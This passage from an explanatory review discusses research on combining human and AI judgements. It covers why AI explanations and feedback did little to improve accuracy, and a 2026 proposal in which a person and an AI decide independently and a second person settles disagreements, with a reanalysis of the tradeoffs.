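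In the experiments with book and beer reviews, participants learned after every review whether they had been right, but explanations changed their accuracy by only −2 to +1 points in Guo and colleagues' reanalysis, so the pattern is not an effect of explanations. The combination of person and AI may have done well because the researchers had picked reviews on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combinations did worse than the better partner alone when that partner was the AI (g = −0.54) and better when it was the person (g = 0.46). However, Berger and colleagues added this and other features of the experiments to their analysis one at a time to see whether they explained the result, and the direction of the effect stayed the same.

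Some evidence from real work is consistent with their proposal. The fraud analysts said they missed the feedback they normally get, and Zara's managers followed their pricing tool more after the company began showing them the revenue they had earned. But feedback at work is often late or incomplete. A retailer may hear about a fraud only weeks later, when the cardholder complains, and may never learn whether a purchase it declined was honest. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that delayed or unreliable feedback makes learning harder.

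The obvious next experiment would give experts an AI score with or without an explanation, and with or without feedback. If Berger and colleagues are right, the effect of explanations should grow over time in the groups that get feedback.

### Keeping the human and AI judgements separate

If people struggle to tell good advice from bad even with an explanation, another option is not to show them the advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose that a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. For yes/no questions, assuming that everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally accurate, the accuracy of this method is:

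accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the combined accuracy is about 83%, higher than either alone.

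Berger and colleagues tested the method on data from earlier experiments by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI, then compared the results with those of people who had received explained AI advice. The separate judgements were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. The only experts were the dermatologists from the 2024 melanoma study. For them, separate judgements raised accuracy by 3 points, whereas explanations had brought no significant gain over the prediction alone.

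All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews. Unaided people were right only 51% of the time on that task, so a second person settled disagreements little better than chance. The formula gives about 69% accuracy there, far below the AI's 87%.

The score of 11 out of 16 probably overstates how well the method works. In three of the 16 conditions, people saw an explanation but no prediction. In a fourth, they saw the prediction and the AI's overall accuracy but no explanation of the individual answer. A fifth used the random heatmap. The other 11 conditions paired a prediction with a genuine explanation.

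The method works because people are reluctant to change their minds. Across ten datasets in which the AI gave advice without explanations, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 34% of the time when it was right. A second person who judged the case independently agreed with the AI in 71% of these cases. But the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who received advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the second person agreed with it only 47% of the time.

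Separate judgements are therefore more accurate overall when the AI is usually right. But when the AI was wrong, they were about 12 points less accurate than the judgements of people who received its advice. That could make the method unsuitable where an AI error is especially dangerous, as in the hospital experiment with biased models.

It also takes more labor, because 22% to 49% of cases in the datasets without explanations needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest giving that job to senior experts, who would then see only the cases on which a junior colleague and the AI disagree. But the comparison with explained AI is uneven, because part of the advantage may come from having a second opinion. A fairer test would also let people with explained AI consult a colleague equally often.
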